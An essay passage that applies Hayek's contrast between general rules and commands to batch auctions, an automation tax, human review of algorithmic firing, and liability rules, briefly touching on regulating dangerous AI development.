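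Hayek thought governments should have a role in setting general rules. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he compared such rules to signposts, and commands to telling people which road to take. He accepted limits on working hours and bans on poisonous substances, provided that they applied to all producers alike. A government needs less knowledge to write a general rule than to issue a command, because people can use what they know about their own circumstances to decide how to follow the rule.

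By this standard, batch auctions do well. The exchange only needs to know that nobody outside the race benefits when trades happen a few millionths of a second sooner. It doesn't need to know what any share is worth or who should own it. It still has to choose the length of the interval, and may choose badly. The automation tax requires much more knowledge, since a government would have to estimate how much spending each automated task takes away from other firms.

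Requiring human review when employers fire people prescribes a method before anyone has shown that it works. Lawmakers could instead make an employer pay whenever it fires someone wrongly, however it reached the decision. Employers could then try trained reviewers, better software or a second system from another vendor, and would have a reason to keep whichever made the fewest mistakes.

That approach depends on workers being able to prove a decision was wrong. Uber drivers got evidence for their claims by using their right under the GDPR to see their own data. Turki reports that the Commission's proposal could let employers refuse such requests when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. Compensation also works badly when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay, as it would in a race to build dangerous AI. In that case, lawmakers would have to set limits in advance,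 even though they would know less about the systems than the companies building them.
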